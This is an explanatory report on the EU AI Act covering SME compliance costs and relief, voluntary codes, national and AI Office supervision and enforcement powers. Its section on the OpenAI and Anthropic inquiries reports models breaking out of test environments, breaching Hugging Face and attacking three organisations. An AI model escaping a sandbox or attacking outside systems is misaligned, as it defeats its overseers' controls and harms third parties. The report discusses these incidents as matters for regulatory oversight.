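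A hub could help the Lisbon start-up find training or funding, but none of the four testing networks specialises in recruitment. A small firm that makes farm robots or software for hospital scans would find a network that specialises in its field. Under recital 147, the Commission should also open the testing facilities, as far as possible, to laboratories that help assess medical devices.

Article 58 requires authorities to direct sandbox participants to these services where relevant. There appears to be no public count of firms that have used them to prepare for the AI Act. The EU set up the services for broader purposes, and the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so a low count would not prove much.

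### What does compliance cost?

The best-known estimates of compliance costs date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. In a study for the Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and its partners divided each requirement into tasks, estimated the hours each would take, and multiplied the hours by typical wages. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the requirements would cost up to about €29,000, or 17% of that amount. The Commission's impact assessment gave a lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for the conformity assessment.

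Quality management was much more expensive. The CEPS study estimated that a firm without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, used these figures in a July 2021 report by Benjamin Mueller. It calculated that an SME with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. It estimated the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years.

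That September, three of the CEPS researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. They pointed out that the 17% figure was for a company that did none of the required work already, while most companies do some testing and documentation anyway. They also argued that the €31 billion total was calculated as if all AI spending went on high-risk systems, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of applications to be high-risk.

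CEPS was right about the total. The figure for a single small firm is harder to dismiss, because it roughly equals the top estimate for setting up a quality management system plus a year's maintenance. A medical device maker will usually have such a system already, but a two-year-old software start-up probably won't. The start-up may also have only one product to spread the cost over.

None of these figures measures what firms have paid. They also predate the final text, the simplified forms and the technical standards. In recital 2 of the Omnibus, the lawmakers concede that delays have made the burden "heavier than expected", but they don't give an amount. The regular assessment they asked for in recital 143 would be useful here.

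### Is the relief too thin, or too generous?

Small firms have reason to find this support limited. Article 63 simplifies part of the quality management system but leaves every other duty in place, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. This work costs a provider much the same however many customers it has. EUbusiness reports that SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wants the Commission to concentrate on the smallest companies. On that view, extending benefits to firms with hundreds of staff is the wrong priority.

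KIBV (2026), the German AI industry's association, defends the extension because companies that have just outgrown the SME limits, it argues, have the same trouble as SMEs with compliance and raising capital. This is plausible for a firm with 260 staff but less so for one with 740, which can afford a compliance department.

The objection to any relief is that a system's potential for harm does not depend on its maker's size. If a large recruitment agency buys the Lisbon start-up's program, the mistakes of 15 people could affect hundreds of thousands of applicants. Clearview AI, for example, is a small American company that collected more than 30 billion photographs of faces from the internet. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million under the GDPR, which has no lower ceiling for small firms. The AI Act now bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition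 databases, but an SME with a turnover of €20 million that broke this ban would face a fine of at most €1.4 million under the Act.

Read literally, Article 99 is even more lenient towards a start-up that had no turnover in the previous year, because a cap of 7% of turnover would be zero. A court might not accept that reading, and an authority could still order the product off the market.

The lawmakers answer the objection by saying that they have reduced the paperwork and kept the protection. Under Article 17, even the smallest provider must keep the "degree of rigour" that compliance requires. Their answer is reasonably convincing for simpler forms, free sandbox places and training, which help firms that are trying to comply. Lower fine ceilings are harder to defend, because they don't reduce the cost of compliance and they give most help to firms that break the rules. A small firm can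 break an unclear rule by accident, but authorities must already take that into account when they set the fine.

Many start-ups build on a large company's model and need information from that company to document their own system. Even before the Omnibus, Article 25 required the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it would provide. Since July 2026, Article 99, as amended by the Omnibus, has expressly allowed fines for breaching this duty. This change may help small firms more than some of the benefits meant specifically for them.

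### Voluntary codes of conduct

Most small firms that develop AI will never make a high-risk system. For them, recital 165 and Article 95 provide for voluntary codes of conduct. A firm can write its own code or join one that an industry association has drawn up. (These are separate from the codes of practice for general-purpose models and labelling, which help firms meet binding duties.)

A code can commit providers to some or all of the high-risk requirements, adapted to the lower risk of their systems. The maker of a customer service chatbot might promise to test it for bias and publish a summary of its training data. Codes can also cover other matters, such as energy use, accessibility and the diversity of the development team, and makers of high-risk systems can adopt these commitments too. Recital 165 calls for clear objectives, indicators to measure progress, and the involvement of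 groups such as trade unions and consumer organisations.

The AI Office and member states must encourage voluntary codes of conduct and consider the needs of SMEs and, since the Omnibus, SMCs. But a firm that follows a code gets no legal advantage, and measuring progress and consulting outside groups cost money. Large companies can afford this more easily and have more of a reputation to protect. More than 100 companies signed the first voluntary pledges under the Commission's AI Pact in September 2024, but the Pact was mainly a way to prepare for the Act's binding rules.

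A code is most useful to a small firm whose customers ask for evidence of good practice, or one that expects to enter a high-risk market later. For example, a start-up that sells interview-scheduling software could use a code to develop its testing and documentation before its software starts ranking applicants. The Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the codes have led firms to apply the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

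## Who checks AI systems and models, and what can they do?

Recitals 155 to 164 of the EU AI Act describe two kinds of supervision. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission, through its AI Office, checks general-purpose AI models, such as the large language model inside that program. Since July 2026, the AI Office has also been the only supervisor of many systems that large technology companies build on their own models.

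### What providers must monitor and report

Providers are the first to check their own systems. Under recital 155, anyone who sells a high-risk system should keep watching how it performs, especially if it continues to learn after sale. Article 72 requires them to have a plan for collecting and analysing data throughout the system's life. The hypothetical Lisbon start-up might ask employers how often recruiters overrule its hiring tool's rankings, and regularly check whether the tool ranks women lower than men with similar experience.

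The original Act required the Commission to issue a compulsory template for this plan by February 2026. The European Union's Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to give providers more flexibility, but a small firm may now have only three months with the template before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a probable link between the system and the incident. It also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or sometimes the deployer) learns of the incident:

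- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights law.

If the hiring tool unlawfully discriminated against women, the start-up would have 15 days to report it. The start-up might take months to notice, though, because this kind of discrimination often shows up only in statistics. After reporting, it would have to investigate, and it would have to tell the authority before altering the tool in a way that might hide the cause. The authority would have seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

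Articles 72 and 73 have applied since August 2026, the Act's general application date, but they have little practical effect yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that this is because the rules that define high-risk systems start to apply only in December 2027.

### How a national authority investigates

According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, an authority can require the provider of a high-risk system to give it full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing, through a remote connection if necessary. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

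Source code may not reveal much about a hiring tool that runs on a language model, because the tool's behaviour depends largely on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Article 74 does not mention weights.

Testing the product may be more useful. Under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, authorities can inspect premises without warning and buy products under a false identity. Article 74 of the AI Act allows them to use both powers remotely. An inspector could sign up for the hiring tool as a fictitious employer, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the rankings.

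Under Article 85, anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to the authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not require it to investigate each one. Article 86 also lets a rejected applicant ask the employer what part the tool played in the decision.

### From a national order to an EU-wide ban

Suppose the inspector finds that the tool marks women down. Under Article 79, the authority evaluates the tool against all the Act's requirements. If the tool fails, the authority orders the start-up to correct, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline of at most 15 working days. The start-up must correct the tool everywhere in the EU.

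If the operator does nothing, the authority must restrict or ban the tool on its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days for a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and authorities in the other member states must restrict the tool too.

An objection starts the EU safeguard procedure in Article 81. The Commission consults the country that imposed the ban and the company, then decides within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. If the Commission upholds the ban, every member state must follow it; otherwise, the first country must lift it.

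A disputed ban can therefore apply in only one country for half a year, while employers elsewhere keep using the tool. The process is slow, but it prevents one authority's mistake from immediately shutting a product out of the whole EU.

Article 6(3) lets a provider classify its system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk. Article 80 lets the authority overrule that classification, and requires fines if the provider chose it to evade the rules.

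Recital 156 suggests that authorities can act against any AI system that presents a risk, even if the Act sets no specific requirements for it. The articles are narrower. Article 79 allows corrective orders only when a system does not comply with the Act, and Article 82 allows them for a compliant system only if it is high-risk. An authority would have to rely on general product safety law or its powers under the 2019 regulation to deal with a dangerous system that falls into neither group.

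### Banks, police and fundamental rights bodies

Under recital 158, banks and insurers should generally keep their existing supervisors. When a bank uses a high-risk system for its financial services, the national financial supervisor acts as market surveillance authority, unless the government chooses another body. Banking supervisors should also report anything that may concern the European Central Bank to it. Banks therefore avoid a second inspector, and financial supervisors already understand risk models. They may know less about discrimination, which is a serious danger to loan applicants.

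Governments must choose either the data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence to check high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice. When police or migration authorities develop such systems themselves, they keep the technical documentation on their own premises. Inspectors can see or copy it immediately, but only if they have security clearance.

Recital 157 says that equality bodies, data protection authorities and similar organisations should have access to "any documentation created under this Regulation" when they need it for their work. Article 77 originally let them request documents about Annex III systems, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority of the request. Since the Omnibus, they must send the request to that authority, which has to provide the material "without undue delay" and obtain it from the provider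 or deployer if necessary.

The new version is no longer limited to Annex III systems, but an equality body now depends on another office, which has no fixed number of days to respond. Bodies that can already demand information under other laws keep that power and lose little, so the change matters more to bodies with weak powers of their own. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can still ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

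### Which systems does the AI Office supervise?

The new Article 75 goes further than recital 161. It makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The table below applies the new rules to four cases.

| System | Supervisor | Reason |
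|---|---|---|
| A start-up's hiring tool on another firm's model | National market surveillance authority | Different companies supply the system and the model |
| A developer's chatbot on its own model | AI Office | One company supplies both |
| A bank's credit-scoring system | National financial supervisor, as a rule | Financial institutions are an exception, even if they build the model themselves |
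| A recommender in a very large platform | AI Office | The system is part of the platform, whoever built the model |

In the first case, the AI Office still supervises the underlying model. If the national authority cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about that model, it can ask the Office for help. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

The AI Office supervises the chatbot's developer, but national authorities still supervise a retailer that uses the chatbot to answer customers.

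There are other exceptions for systems built on a company's own model. They cover regulated products under Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems that police and border authorities provide. (Read literally, the last exception applies only "insofar as" the systems fall under Article 74(6), which is about banks. This condition was presumably meant for the financial institutions in the same sentence.)

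Most recommenders are not high-risk, so the AI Office would mainly check whether a platform's recommender uses banned forms of manipulation. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, it should start from the risk assessments and audits the platform already carries out under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under the same recital, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission enforces both laws against these platforms, so a company could stop one part of the Commission from using evidence that another part already has.

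Central supervision makes sense for a chatbot that works in much the same way in 27 countries, but it means that a national authority that sees the chatbot causing harm can no longer act against the developer on its own. The authority must send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and identifies the rules the company may have broken. The Office has four months to say whether it will act, but there is no deadline for finishing an investigation.

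### The AI Office's powers over systems

Articles 75a to 75d, which the Omnibus added, set out how the Office investigates the systems it supervises. The Office can ask for information by simple request, which the company may decline, or by a binding decision. In either case, it can fine a company that gives a false answer.

The Office's officials can also enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

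The power to enter premises applies only to those "located in the Union". An American developer might have a sales or policy office in Dublin but keep its engineers and computers in California. The Office would then probably rely more on its power to order access to the system and explanations of how it works.

A company can offer commitments to fix the problem. Under Article 75b, the Office can make these commitments binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. Otherwise, the Office sends the company its preliminary findings before deciding whether the company has infringed the Act. It can then impose fines up to the Article 99 ceilings.

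It can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection, ignores an order or breaks a binding commitment. The maximum is 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion takes in an average of €100 million a day, so it could have to pay up to €5 million for each day of delay. (The sentence could also mean 5% of annual turnover per day, or about €1.8 billion, but the lawmakers can hardly have intended that.)

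The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine or daily penalty. The Office must publish its decisions on infringements and commitments, and its power to penalise an infringement generally expires after five years.

### The AI Office's powers over models

Articles 88 to 94 set separate rules for general-purpose models. All developers of these models must document them, give information to firms that build on them, and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, classed as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

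An investigation can begin with the AI Office's own monitoring or a request from a national authority. Firms that build on a model can also complain, as the Lisbon start-up could if its supplier withheld the information it needs.

The scientific panel, the Commission's group of independent experts, can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. Recital 163 describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups", but Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers in response. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

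Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can access the model through a programming interface or its source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a qualified alert. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

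Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine under Article 101 at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing access to a model can also lead to a fine.

Unlike the rules on systems, these articles do not allow officials to enter a developer's premises or provide for daily penalties. The Office therefore has stronger powers to investigate a company's chatbot than to investigate the model inside it. It may be able to partly overcome this limit, because it can use findings from a chatbot inspection for any purpose under the Act.

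### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over models on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first inquiries concern incidents from that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

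In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

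On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. If the models were unreleased, the companies can rely on Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

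The Commission has two good replies. The exclusion does not cover tests on a model already on sale, and Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

A third possible reply is that the models attacked real organisations, and Article 2(8) does not exclude testing "in real world conditions" from the Act. This reply is weaker because the Act uses that term for planned trials, and the companies did not plan these attacks.

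Timing may also be a problem. The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine developers for breaching them began in August 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI could object that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined OpenAI for failures that continued into August, or for misleading answers to the Commission's requests.

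### Is enforcement too slow?

More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. AI companies can release several new models in that time, so a decision may concern models that few people still use.

The Commission's answer, given by Virkkunen, is that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". The Commission also had no power to compel answers before August, and it has not been especially slow by its own past standards. Under the DSA, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later, a pace that would be too slow for AI models.

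Staffing is a more serious concern. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began. The AI Office as a whole is larger, and it can hire outside experts. But the Omnibus gave it more chatbots to supervise, along with AI in the largest platforms. The Office can recover the cost of investigating a system from a company that broke the rules, but the money arrives too late to fund the investigation.

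The Commission must also adopt implementing acts under Articles 92 and 101 on how it evaluates models and what safeguards developers have before a fine. Under Article 75d, it "may" adopt further rules on access to its files in cases about systems. In practice it will need to, because Article 75c leaves it to the same implementing act to specify what interrupts the five-year time limit. These procedural rules matter because large companies will look for procedural mistakes when they challenge a fine in court.

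Governments have also been slow to set up national authorities, although they had to publish the authorities' contact details by 2 August 2025. Those that did act chose very different arrangements. Italy gave the main tasks to two national agencies, while Ireland named 15 authorities in September 2025.

The delay does less harm while the high-risk rules are not in force, but the prohibitions already apply and someone has to enforce them. The delay also weakens the new division of work with the AI Office. A national authority must send its requests through the country's single point of contact, so a country that has not named one cannot start the four-month deadline.
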